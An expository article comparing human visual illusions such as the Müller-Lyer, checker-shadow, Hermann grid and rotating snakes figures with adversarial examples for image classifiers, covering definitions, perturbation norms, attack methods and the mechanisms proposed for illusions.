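# Visual illusions as natural adversarial examples for human vision

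## What visual illusions and adversarial examples are

A visual illusion is a systematic mismatch between how something looks and a stated physical measure of it. For example, one of two equally long lines may look longer, or a still printed pattern may appear to turn. The error goes the same way each time, unlike an occasional mistake or blurred vision. The term "adversarial example" comes from computer science and means an input, such as a photograph, that somebody has altered, usually slightly and by a computer search, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed. A standard example is a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels "gibbon" after a change too small for people to notice.

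Visual illusions and adversarial examples both cause a capable visual system to make repeatable errors, so illusions could be seen as the adversarial examples of human vision. How well the comparison holds depends on how the two terms are defined, and especially on what counts as the correct answer.

### Six standard figures

In 1889, Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German psychiatrist and sociologist, published what may be the most studied figure in psychology. It consists of two straight lines of equal length. One has a pair of short fins at each end that fold back over the line, as on a double-headed arrow. The other has fins that spread away from the line, so that each end looks like a letter Y. The line with the spreading fins looks longer. Vision scientists call the fins inducers, meaning the parts of a figure that cause the illusion. Inducers don't have to be straight, or even be lines.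 *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) collects variants made with semicircles, with nothing but nine dots, and with human faces that look towards or away from each other.

The same figure can produce an illusion of length but not of position, which shows why the definition requires a *stated* measure. In a version that joins the two halves end to end, people misjudge the length of a segment but correctly judge the positions of its end points. *The cost of aiming for the best answers* attributes this inconsistency to the different information people use for each question: they judge size from the image on the retina, but judge position by looking straight at the point and using the direction of their eyes.

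The Ponzo figure has two identical horizontal bars, one above the other, between two lines that converge towards the top like railway tracks running into the distance. The upper bar looks longer. The Ebbinghaus figure has two identical discs, one surrounded by a ring of larger discs and the other by a ring of smaller ones. The disc surrounded by smaller ones looks bigger.

Adelson (1995), a vision scientist at MIT, made the checker shadow illusion, in which a green cylinder casts a soft shadow across a checkerboard. Square A, a dark check in full light, looks much darker than square B, a light check in the shadow, but both are the same grey in the image. The Perceptual Science Group @ MIT's *More Evidence* lists two tests that confirm this. The eyedropper tool in an image editor gives red, green and blue values of 120-120-120 for both squares, and covering the picture with a piece of cardboard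 that has two holes in it makes the apparent difference disappear.

Rotating snakes, a design by the Japanese psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, consists of wheels made of concentric rings, with light and dark segments repeating in a fixed order around each ring. The image is still, but the wheels appear to turn, mostly the ones the viewer is not looking at directly. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes the effect to the arrangement of light and dark together with microsaccades, which are tiny involuntary eye movements.

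The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube, made of two overlapping squares of the same size with four slanting lines joining their corners. People see the flat drawing as a three-dimensional cube. After some seconds, the front face seems to move to the back, and later the cube flips again. A figure whose appearance alternates while the figure itself stays the same is called multistable. The Necker cube fits the definition of an illusion only loosely, because the drawing depicts either orientation equally well and neither appearance is more wrong than the other.

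### How to measure an illusion

Researchers measure how much longer a line looks by letting the observer cancel the effect, most simply by adjusting the figure. *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure 13 illusions in 30 people. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the observer saw a reference line about 10.6 cm long on the screen, with fins of about 2 cm, and used a mouse to stretch or shrink the other line until the two looked equal. The adjustable line began each trial at a random length, from roughly a quarter of the reference to more than two and a half times as long, so its starting point gave no hint. Then the lines swapped roles. For most of the illusions, people set the adjustable part too large in one arrangement and too small in the other, and the researchers combined the two errors into a single score.

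The other common way is forced choice, in which the observer sees many pairs of lines of differing lengths and says each time which is longer. The share of "longer" answers rises with true length from near zero to near 100%. The length at which it crosses 50% is the point of subjective equality, the physical setting at which the two lines look equal to that observer. Its distance from true equality measures the illusion. *Confidence is higher in touch than in vision* gives an example from the vertical–horizontal illusion, in which vertical lines look too long. The average point of subjective equality for a vertical bar was 24.6 mm when the horizontal bar was 30 mm. When both were 30 mm, observers almost unanimously called the vertical one longer.

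The steepness of that curve measures how finely a person can tell lengths apart. An illusion is a bias, which greater precision does not necessarily remove, so a person with fine discrimination can still have a large illusion. In the bar experiment, people with finer visual discrimination were not reliably closer to the true 30 mm.

For the Müller-Lyer figure, Amir and Firestone cite a 1992 experiment by Suzuki and Arashida that found a point of subjective equality of 1.28, expressed as a ratio of lengths. This means the line with folded-back fins must be 28% longer than the line with spreading fins for the two to look equal. The Ponzo figure in the same experiment had a much weaker effect, with a ratio of 1.07. Both numbers depend on the drawing and the people tested. Müller-Lyer himself noted that the effect varies with the angle of the fins. The illusion also occurs by touch, with a ratio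 of 1.3 for blindfolded people who traced raised versions of the Müller-Lyer lines with a finger.

### What makes an input adversarial

The formal definition starts from a classifier, a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. To the program, a grey image is a list x of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Write C(x) for the label the program outputs and C\*(x) for the correct label, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, do. Now add a perturbation d to get a new image, x′ = x + d. The new image is an adversarial example if four conditions hold:

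- C(x) = C\*(x): the model labels the original correctly.
- ‖d‖ ≤ ε: the size of the perturbation stays within a chosen budget, epsilon.
- C\*(x′) = C\*(x): the correct label has not changed.
- C(x′) ≠ C(x): the model's output has changed.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, such as "gibbon", and replaces the last condition with C(x′) = t.

The condition on the correct label is hard to check because nobody can compute C\* from the pixels. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, take the label that people gave the original image and assume that a small perturbation cannot change it. They also correct two misunderstandings about the definition. It requires a mistake, but the mistake need not disagree with human judgement and the change need not be invisible. Either requirement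 would make an adversarial example for a human observer impossible by definition.

The meaning of "small" depends on how one measures d. Researchers mostly use the Lp norms, given by ‖d‖ₚ = (Σ|dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where dᵢ is the change to pixel i. Setting p = 2 gives L2, the ordinary Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, the norm approaches the size of the largest single change, which is called L-infinity. L0, by convention, counts the pixels that changed.

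The three measures can rank the same changes very differently. Brightening every pixel of a 100-by-100 grey picture by 0.01 gives an L0 of 10,000, an L2 of 1 and an L-infinity of 0.01, and hardly anyone would notice. If the only change is instead that one black pixel turns white, all three measures equal 1, which is the largest possible value for L-infinity, and there is a visible speck. The two changes are the same size by L2. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, but researchers use them because they are easy to compute and compare.

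The simplest search for a perturbation takes a single step. Training a network means lowering a cost J, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Calculus supplies the gradient of J with respect to the image, which lists, pixel by pixel, whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the cost. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, keep only the signs:

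d = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a fixed amount, epsilon, up or down, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. Later attacks repeat this in smaller steps and find more effective perturbations.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, either +0.1 or −0.1, and sums the results. If each pixel shifts by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.1. If each pixel shifts by the same 0.01 but in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects all add up, and the sum moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. In the panda picture,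 epsilon was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A test on handwritten digits used a much larger epsilon of 0.25, which still left the digits easy for people to read. One type of network got 89.4% of these altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The phenomenon was discovered shortly before this method. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper from a 2013 conference, had used gradients to alter inputs so that they evaded several kinds of classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon and caused most of the surprise with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 norm, that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found one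 that was hard to see. Random noise lowered accuracy far less. A network still classified about half of the digits correctly when noise made them barely readable, but perturbations made for that network reduced its accuracy to zero.

They also found transfer, meaning that an input that fools one system tends to fool others. Among six classifiers trained to recognize digits, perturbations made for one caused another to misclassify 2% to 87% of the altered images, depending on the pair. So the weakness was not simply an accident of one network's training, though for many pairs most of the altered images did not fool the second classifier.

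The problem remains open after more than a decade. *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, as still highly vulnerable to such attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) calls for more robust image encoders after testing these models on naturally occurring hard cases.

### Two ways to understand an illusion

On one view, illusions are the human equivalent of adversarial examples. The fins in the Müller-Lyer figure don't change the lengths of the lines, but they change how a capable observer judges those lengths. The closest experimental support for this view comes from Elsayed and colleagues, who found that perturbations built to mislead networks also influenced the choices of people who saw the images for less than a tenth of a second. They called the result a new class of illusions shared by computer models and the brain. They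 did not make the same claim about the classic illusions, which, they noted, generally do not look like small perturbations of natural images and did not come from an optimization.

The rival view is that most illusions are what a well-designed visual system should produce, given sensible assumptions about the world. Adelson, explaining the checker shadow on the website of the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, writes that the effect shows "the success rather than the failure of the visual system". Vision measures light poorly, but its function is to work out what the objects in view are like, which requires separating the paint on a surface from the light falling on it. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that perception is a best guess from incomplete evidence. Its modern form uses Bayes' rule, the formula for combining prior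 probabilities with new evidence.

Much of the disagreement is over C\*. People judge squares A and B wrongly if the correct answer is the grey value in the image file, but rightly if it is the colour of the board in the scene. *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion*, an entry in the online catalogue Illusions Index, points out that A would be the darker tile on a real checkerboard under a single lamp. The panda error can't be defended this way, because the animal is a panda on any reading of the scene. The same entry objects to the best-guess account on the grounds that no experiment tests directly for unconscious inferences, and that current theories of lightness also draw on simpler contrast mechanisms in the retina and early visual cortex. It is also much less obvious what sensible assumption would make a printed wheel appear to turn.

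The two views also differ on whether losing an illusion would make vision worse. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on its own adversarial examples, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and it became slightly better at classifying ordinary digits. If illusions are failures of that kind, a visual system could in principle lose them without seeing any worse. But if Adelson is right, an observer who saw A and B as the same grey would be worse at telling a white tile in shadow from a dark one in the light.

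## How illusions compare with small adversarial perturbations

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes adversarial examples as "like optical illusions for machines". *Learning Securely*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM, describes optical illusions as the adversarial examples of human vision. The Müller-Lyer figure supports this second description because it meets every part of the definition of an adversarial example except the limit on perturbation size. Its fins make people misjudge the lengths of the lines without changing the correct answer.

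Illusions count as adversarial examples if the definition doesn't require the change to be small and if people really are wrong about the lines. But the examples that alarmed computer scientists had other properties, such as changing the image only slightly and being found by a computer search, which illusions may or may not share. This section compares the two on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Question to ask of an illusion | What settles it |
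|---|---|---|
| Error against a standard | Is the percept wrong, and by what measure? | Mostly argument |
| Size of the change | How much do the inducers alter the image? | Arithmetic |
| Distance from ordinary images | Is the figure unlike what people normally see? | Counterexamples, then image measurements |
| Search against the system | Did somebody find it by testing it on a visual system? | The figure's history |
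| Transfer between observers | Does it fool other people too? | Experiments |
| Persistence when the victim knows | Does it survive the truth? | Experiments |
| Use by an attacker | Does anyone use it to deceive, and with what harm? | Cases and accident records |

### What counts as a visual error

Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, denies that the word "illusion" has any coherent definition, because a percept can depart from one "reality" and match another. For example, one far corner of an Ames room is much more distant than the other, but from a single peephole the room sends the eye the same pattern of light as a rectangular room. People see a rectangular room, and no visual system could do better with that light, so Rogers does not call the percept a mistake. Rogers also defends what people see in the checker shadow, on much the same grounds as Adelson.

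Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, apply this reasoning to a Ponzo figure drawn over railway tracks. The two bars are equal on the page, but in the depicted scene the upper bar would be longer, because it spans more of the track's constant width. A person asked whether the rails converge could correctly answer yes (on the paper) or no (on the ground). A researcher who marks one of these answers wrong has assumed an "all-seeing eye" that knows which reality counts. Felin and his co-authors add that perception is specific to each species, so there is no single neutral reality to check it against.

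Tyler (2022), in *The Nature of Illusions*, replies that an illusion is an experience that the observer can verify as aberrant using the same sense. For example, anyone can lay a ruler along the Ponzo bars. In the Ames room, two people of equal height can swap corners, and the viewer sees one grow and the other shrink. Where no such check is possible, Tyler counts the percept as neither true nor illusory. A stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows the law of refraction, which counts against Rogers's further suggestion that effects stop being illusions once scientists explain them. Todorović (2020), in *What Are Visual Illusions?*, reviews the criticisms at length and concludes that the notion of illusion is viable if suitably reformulated.

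Tyler's ruler shows that ordinary people can use the page as a standard, although it does not prove that the page is the right one. This is enough for the argument, provided the question is explicit. For example, "How long is this line on the paper?" has one answer, and people looking at the Müller-Lyer figure get it wrong. But "Is square A darker than square B?" is ambiguous because it could be about the ink or the board.

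The defence that a percept is right about the depicted scene is convincing for the checker shadow and plausible for the Ponzo figure. The defence is weak for the Müller-Lyer figure, because it's unclear what scene the figure depicts. Rogers classes it as an "impoverished" stimulus and admits that there is still no satisfactory explanation of it.

For adversarial examples, as for illusions, people have to decide what counts as the correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues point out that a perturbed photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real physical scene, though nobody disputes that the perturbed photograph of a panda should be labelled "panda".

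### The size of the change

If the two bare lines of the Müller-Lyer figure are the original image, the fins are the perturbation. We assume a greyscale image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, in which each of the eight fins covers 60 by 3 pixels. We compare the fins with an attack that shifts every pixel by 8/255, a common limit on perturbation size in research on adversarial examples.

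| | Pixels changed (L0) | Largest change (L-infinity) | Euclidean length (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fins, black on white | 1,440 (0.24%) | 1.0 | √1,440 ≈ 38 |
| 8/255 on every pixel | 600,000 (100%) | 0.031 | 0.031 × √600,000 ≈ 24 |

The two changes are similar in size by L2, but by L-infinity the fins are 32 times larger, which is as large as a change can be. Everyone sees the fins, while the other change would be hard to notice in a photograph. So the fins in the standard figure are not a small perturbation in the sense of the famous panda example. Fins only 8/255 darker than the background would fit the budget easily, with an L2 of about 1.2, but someone would have to test whether such faint fins still make a line look longer.

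How much this matters depends on how well Lp norms capture the changes people see. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, notes that a slight rotation produces a large Lp distance although people barely notice it, while erasing a few important edges produces a small distance but changes what people see. Borji would drop the limit on perturbation size and keep the rest of the definition of an adversarial example, with experts or accurate physical measurements supplying the correct answer. The Müller-Lyer figure then qualifies, because people's judgment of the line lengths disagrees with a ruler, though Borji rejects the comparison with illusions on other grounds.

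The closest machine counterpart of the fins is probably the adversarial patch, a sticker that makes a network label a banana "toaster" when placed beside it. Like the fins, the patch is easy to see, covers a small area and doesn't alter the object itself. Other illusions are harder to describe as a small change to an original. The Necker cube and the rotating snakes have no obvious unaltered version that people see correctly. If the original of the checker shadow is two grey patches on a plain background, the "perturbation" is almost the entire picture.

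### Errors of magnitude and errors of category

The fins make a line look longer or shorter, and the shadow makes a square look lighter. These are errors of magnitude, whereas calling a panda a gibbon is an error of category. A forced choice can turn an error of magnitude into an error of category, because when people must say which of two lines is longer, the fins can change their answer. This happens only when the lengths are fairly close, within about 28% for the version that Suzuki and Arashida measured. Even then, the fins change only how long a line looks and can't make it look like a different kind of object.

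In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) make the strongest case against the analogy. They argue that adversarial examples are so troubling because an attacker can start from any image and reach any label. By changing each pixel in a photograph of bananas by no more than 1% of the full range, they could make a standard network, ResNet-50, answer "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile", as they chose. Their "crocodile conjecture" holds that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile. Illusions, by contrast, depend on particular configurations, so they conclude that "None of the visual illusions we know are adversarial examples". At most, if people did have adversarial examples, those might count as a new kind of illusion.

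Wichmann and Geirhos admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. They describe a test that could refute it, in which people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" while looking straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with the same 1% limit.

The closest evidence falls well short of showing that small perturbations create adversarial examples for humans. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people images altered by 32 levels on the 0–255 scale, for 63 or 71 milliseconds. People made more mistakes on these images than when the same perturbation was upside down. When neither available answer was correct, they chose the one the perturbation favoured more often than chance. Wichmann and Geirhos object that readers often take this as proof of adversarial examples for humans. The change was about twelve times Wichmann and Geirhos's limit, people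 were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered images, and the choices were between similar things such as cats and dogs.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, later found an effect with changes of only 2 levels, which is within the crocodile limit. They showed people two nearly identical pictures of an object such as a vase and asked which was more cat-like. People chose the picture perturbed towards "cat" more than half the time, although they still saw a vase and typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. Tiny perturbations therefore bias people's choices slightly in one direction, which is more like the Müller-Lyer error than the gibbon label.

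### Illusions as out-of-distribution errors

Out-of-distribution errors are failures that may occur when a system meets images outside the range it learned from. *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that illusions are the original biological case. It argues that the visual cortex compresses what the eyes receive into a summary, using assumptions that suit the everyday world, and that a well-chosen stimulus can exploit those assumptions. In academic work, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) similarly suggests that illusions and adversarial examples both push an input off the "manifold" of natural inputs, the small region that ordinary images occupy among all possible arrangements of pixels. *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gomez-Villa and colleagues,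 2019) states that all visual illusions have statistics unlike those of natural images.

The proposal that illusions come from unusual images is false as a universal rule. An Ames room is unusual, but the light at its peephole is exactly the light from an ordinary room, so no measurement of the image could mark it as unusual. Hirsch and Tal (2020), in *Color Visual Illusions*, generated colour illusions that look like natural images, which they regard as the illusions of everyday life. Unusual images also don't always cause illusions. Two equal lines with plain crossbars at their ends are about as unlike a photograph as the Müller-Lyer figure is, and they look equal. A more modest version of the proposal could survive, in which illusions occur when a cue that normally accompanies some property of a scene appears without it. Testing that requires natural scene statistics, which are measurements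 of how often such cues and properties occur together.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay, who had considered the idea but wasn't fully convinced, raised three difficulties, one of which was that adversarial pictures can produce seemingly arbitrary wrong labels, while illusions produce a small set of easily described errors. The essay's author replied that most adversarial inputs fool only a particular model, and that even illusions that seem general fail on some people. This doesn't explain the arbitrary labels. A better answer might be that attackers can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, so there could be arbitrary human errors that nobody has found.

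The commenter also asked why some adversarial inputs are so hard to detect when most illusions are easy to catch. The author replied that this is true of the illusions *we are aware of*, which is a fair point, since nobody can catalogue an illusion that hasn't been noticed. The remaining difficulty was that researchers who deal with one class of adversarial input keep discovering another, slightly harder one, whereas illusions seem easier to list. The author was not surprised, because human categories will always have borderline cases. That doesn't explain the altered panda, however, which is not a borderline case of a gibbon.

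### Search, transfer and attack

Borji's main objection to the analogy is that creating an illusion takes skill and a lot of work, while a single step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example for many images. *Adversarial Examples for human vision* (2018), a blog post, says that illusion artists draw a pattern, look at it, add or remove elements, and look again. This is also a search, but a slow one. Attackers who cannot see inside a commercial classifier do something similar by sending it images, using its outputs to train a copy, and attacking the copy. Communications of the ACM reports that after 800 queries to each, researchers could fool classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 96% and 89% of the time. Illusion artists don't need to train a copy because they can test patterns on their own visual systems, which work like the viewer's.

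People found some illusions without searching for them. After someone watches a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to move. The café wall illusion, in which straight lines look slanted, is named after a real wall in Bristol. These illusions are closer to what machine-learning researchers call "natural adversarial examples", which are unmodified photographs that networks tend to get wrong. Wichmann and Geirhos dislike that name because they consider these simply hard images. Researchers now also make illusions by optimizing images against models instead of drawing them by hand.

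The artist's method depends on transfer, since a pattern that worked only on its maker would be useless. Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer varied widely between the digit classifiers they tested. The equivalent measure for an illusion is the share of observers whose point of subjective equality moves in the same direction, which can only be found by testing varied groups of people.

Persistence is harder to compare. Tyler counts an appearance as an illusion only if it stays distorted after the observer has checked the facts, but an ordinary image classifier has no separate store of knowledge that could contradict its label. Retraining the classifier would change the system itself. How much knowledge or practice weakens an illusion in people is an empirical question.

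OpenAI's definition requires an attacker who designed the input to cause a mistake. Müller-Lyer was not attacking anyone, but other people do use illusions to mislead. *BAIT* (2026) presents a method for displaying data on phones that uses illusions to distort the judgements of shoulder surfers, people who read a screen over its owner's shoulder. The consequences may still differ. OpenAI's example of a dangerous attack is a stop sign with stickers that make an autonomous car read it as a different sign. Borji argues that illusions do people very little harm, because human vision gave up a negligible amount of accuracy in exchange for great robustness and does not make "deadly mistakes". Testing that claim would require accident records.

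## Illusions sorted by the mechanism that produces them

The seven criteria treat illusions as a single group, but how closely an illusion resembles an adversarial example depends partly on its cause. A mirage and a Müller-Lyer figure have little in common except that both mislead people. Similarly, wrongly applying a useful rule about depth to a flat drawing is a different kind of fault from a quirk in the timing of nerve signals.

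### Gregory's grid and later schemes

The psychologist Richard Gregory classified illusions by how they appear and by what causes them. *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (Gregory, 1997) names four kinds of appearance after errors of language. An ambiguity has more than one reading, in a distortion the viewer misjudges a quantity, a paradox looks impossible, and a fiction contains something that isn't there. The four kinds of cause are disturbed light, disturbed nerve signals, general rules that vision applies to every scene, and knowledge about particular objects.

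| | Optics | Neural signals | General rules | Knowledge of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Mist | Retinal rivalry | Figure and ground | Hollow face |
| Distortion | Mirage | Café wall | Müller-Lyer | Size–weight |
| Paradox | Looking-glass | Rotating spiral | Penrose triangle | Magritte's mirror |
| Fiction | Rainbow | After-images | Kanizsa triangle | Faces in the fire |

In the hollow-face illusion, for example, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face that bulges outwards, because real faces are almost never hollow. The optics column matters least for the comparison with adversarial examples. In a mirage, air bends the light before it reaches the eye, so a camera would record the mirage too.

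The café wall and the Müller-Lyer figure both distort lines, but Gregory attributes them to different causes. The café wall has rows of dark and light tiles separated by thin grey "mortar" lines. Its distortion disappears when the mortar is brighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones, which suggests that it comes from early signals about brightness. The Müller-Lyer figure does not seem to depend on brightness. Briscoe (2010), in *Perceiving the Present*, cites an experiment by Hamburger, Hansen and Gegenfurtner in which nine geometric illusions, including this one, were just as strong when drawn in colours of equal brightness. Gregory called his classification grid tentative and admitted that "litmus test" criteria for placing an illusion in it hardly exist.

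Changizi, Hsieh and colleagues (2008), in *Perceiving the Present and a Systematization of Illusions*, tried to sort more than 50 kinds of illusion into 28 classes and explain them all by a single cause. They proposed that vision compensates for the delay in nerve signals by showing a walking person the scene as it will be a moment later. In their account, a still picture causes an illusion when it contains a cue that normally accompanies forward movement, such as converging lines. Seven such cues, combined with four ways a scene can change, give the 28 classes.

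Briscoe objects that three of the classes are empty and that others fit the evidence badly. The scheme predicts that small discs make the disc they surround look bigger, but it doesn't predict the other half of the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which large discs make it look smaller. People also see converging lines and the other cues all the time while standing still, so those cues can't be enough to signal movement. Briscoe's criticisms favour the older and less elegant view that illusions have many causes. Todorović instead uses a two-by-two scheme based on whether a percept is accurate and whether it is illusory, which leaves the question of mechanism open.

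### The Hermann grid and lateral inhibition

The Hermann grid is a set of white streets between black squares. Grey smudges appear at the crossings, except at the one the viewer is looking at. Illusions Index's *Hermann Grid* describes Baumgartner's classic 1960 explanation, which involves ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Each cell responds to light in a small region of the retina, called its receptive field. In one common type, light in the centre of the field excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, an effect called lateral inhibition.

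When the centre of the receptive field is on a crossing, bright streets enter the ring from four sides, compared with two when it is in the middle of a street. Suppose that light in the centre adds 10 to the response and each bright area in the ring subtracts 2. The response is then 10 − 8 = 2 at a crossing and 10 − 4 = 6 in a street, so the crossing looks darker. The smudge vanishes under direct gaze because receptive fields at the centre of the retina are small enough to fit inside a crossing.

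In *Stopping the Hermann grid illusion by sine distortion*, Geier tested this explanation by bending the streets into gentle waves while keeping the crossings at right angles, so that each ring received the same amount of light as before. If the explanation were right, the smudges would have stayed, but they disappeared. According to an abstract reproduced in Bach's *Grid Illusions, curved, Hermann Grid*, an amplitude of less than a tenth of the wave's period was enough to remove the smudges for the 29 people measured.

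The explanation also fails to predict when the smudges will persist. Schiller and Carvey (2005), in *The Hermann grid illusion revisited*, changed the grid in ways that should have altered the difference between ganglion cell responses, but the smudges remained. They propose that the illusion arises in the visual cortex, in cells with elongated receptive fields that respond to lines of a particular orientation. MIT's *The Neural Control of Vision* explains that some of these cells respond weakly to the black squares even though their fields are centred on white, and the person sees darkness there. Bach instead suggests that the cortex must normally undo the effects of the retina's receptive fields, since every image passes through them, and that this correction may fail for the grid.

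### The rotating snakes and response timing

Each ring of the rotating snakes repeats four shades in the order black, dark grey, white, light grey, and the wheel appears to turn in that direction. Conway, Kitaoka and colleagues (2005) tested an explanation based on timing in *Neural Basis for a Powerful Static Motion Illusion*. A motion detector in the brain compares signals from two neighbouring points and responds when one arrives just before the other, as happens when an object passes them in turn. If a black patch produces a faster signal than the dark grey patch beside it, the detector responds as if something had moved from the black patch to the grey one.

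Conway and colleagues recorded from motion-sensitive cells in the visual cortex of three macaques. Responses to black or white bars peaked 10 to 20 milliseconds earlier than responses to grey bars. This difference explains the motion from black to dark grey and from white to light grey. But the steps from dark grey to white and from light grey to black go from a slow signal to a fast one, which should produce motion in the wrong direction.

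The researchers explain these two steps by a known effect in which a moving spot appears to move backwards when it changes from darker than its background to lighter, or from lighter to darker. Dark grey is darker than the background and white is lighter, so the reversal corrects the direction of these two steps, and all four steps then produce apparent motion in the same direction. People who saw each pair of shades separately also tended to report motion in the direction of the full illusion.

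Each still pair produces only a weak motion signal. In MT, a cortical area specialized for motion, cells responded over ten times as strongly to real motion in their preferred direction as to motion in the opposite direction. For the still pairs, the difference was only about 20%. The full figure works because it repeats the pairs many times, all in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial perturbations in much the same way, as many tiny pixel changes that add up.

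In *Illusory motion from change over time in the response to contrast*, Backus and Oruç (2005) reversed every other element of such a pattern. The elements then hardly seemed to move, just as pixel changes with random signs mostly cancel. They suggest that ordinary scenes also produce stray motion signals all the time, but that these signals rarely line up. They found one exception in a closed Venetian blind on a shaded wall. Each slat went from dark to light, and the window seemed to drift slowly downwards. They also describe how Kitaoka found such strong patterns by making hundreds of variations, keeping the ones that seemed to move most and varying those again.

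Timing may not be the whole explanation. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, produce the illusion in a model with ordinary motion detectors whose outputs saturate, so doubling a strong input less than doubles the output. In the simplest version, the pattern replaces a plain grey field, and each detector's output depends on the difference in brightness between two neighbouring patches. If black is 0, dark grey 0.05, white 1 and light grey 0.5, brightness around one cycle rises by 0.05 and 0.95, then falls by 0.5 twice, so without saturation the outputs cancel. Taking the square root of each step is a simple way to add saturation. The rises then add up to about 1.20 and the falls to about 1.41, which leaves a net motion signal.

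The model also predicts that certain greys reverse the rotation. Atala-Gérard and Bach (2017), in *Rotating Snakes Illusion*, had already found this reversal by having people adjust the speed of a turning wheel until it looked still. However, the reversed illusion is weaker than the normal one, whereas the model predicts that the two are equally strong.

### The motion aftereffect and adaptation

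The apparent upward drift of the rocks beside a waterfall, which Robert Addams described at the Falls of Foyers in Scotland in 1834, is a motion aftereffect. The usual explanation is adaptation, a drop in a cell's response after prolonged stimulation. Laparra and Malo (2015), in *Visual aftereffects and sensory nonlinearities from a single statistical framework*, work through a standard model of it:

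rᵢ = cᵢ^β / (1 + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ aⱼ^β)

Here cᵢ is the raw response of detector i, and rᵢ is its output after adaptation. Each related detector j has recent activity aⱼ, which suppresses detector i with strength Hᵢⱼ. The exponent β sets how quickly responses level off.

Suppose β and H are both 1, and a still rock gives both an "up" detector and a "down" detector a raw response of 1. If neither detector has been active recently, both outputs are 1, and the rock looks still. The waterfall leaves the "down" detector with recent activity of 1, so its output falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, while the "up" detector's output stays at 1. The next stage of processing doesn't correct for this adaptation, so it treats the imbalance as upward motion. Laparra and Malo's full simulation produced the same error, although they had not tuned it to produce an illusion.

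This mechanism does not require human knowledge or reasoning. *Motion Discrimination and the Motion Aftereffect in Mouse Vision* reports that prolonged viewing of motion affects mice much as it affects primates. But the account has gaps. *Falling Waters and Rising Rocks* (Wade, 2017) mentions an 1878 observation that no aftereffect followed when the whole visual field moved, though one might expect the detectors to adapt then too.

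Mechanisms can also work in sequence. In *Motion Aftereffects From Moving Illusions*, Anstis (2018) had people adapt to a moving café wall pattern, whose horizontal lines look tilted. The direction of the aftereffect matched the lines' apparent tilt, not their real orientation.

### Rival explanations of the Müller-Lyer figure

Gregory placed the Müller-Lyer figure under general rules because the fins look like corners drawn in perspective. Spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room seen from inside, while folded-back fins resemble the near corner of a building seen from outside. If two objects produce images of equal size on the retina, the more distant one must be larger. Vision normally corrects for this by scaling up whatever is farther away, so a line treated as 10% farther away would look 10% longer. Gregory proposed that the fins trigger this scaling even when the texture of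 the paper makes the drawing look flat. As evidence, he reports that the distortion disappears when people see the figure as real corners in depth.

Other explanations don't involve depth. One is that people can't fully separate the line from its fins, so their estimate of its length is partly an average. For a 10 cm line with 2 cm fins at 45 degrees, the distance between fin tips at opposite ends is about 12.8 cm if the fins spread outwards and 7.2 cm if they fold back. If this distance contributes a quarter of the estimate and the line the rest, the two lines look 10.7 cm and 9.3 cm long, a difference of about 15%.

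Blurring could have a similar effect. When vision loses fine detail, the end of the line and its two fins merge into a single dark blob. The centre of the blob is beyond the end of the line if the fins spread outwards, but short of it if they fold back. Anyone who took these centres as the ends of the line would overestimate its length in the first case and underestimate it in the second, as people do in the illusion. Amir and Firestone list further theories, including one in which the fins make eye movements overshoot the ends of the line. Howe and Purves instead derive the illusion from measurements of natural scenes.

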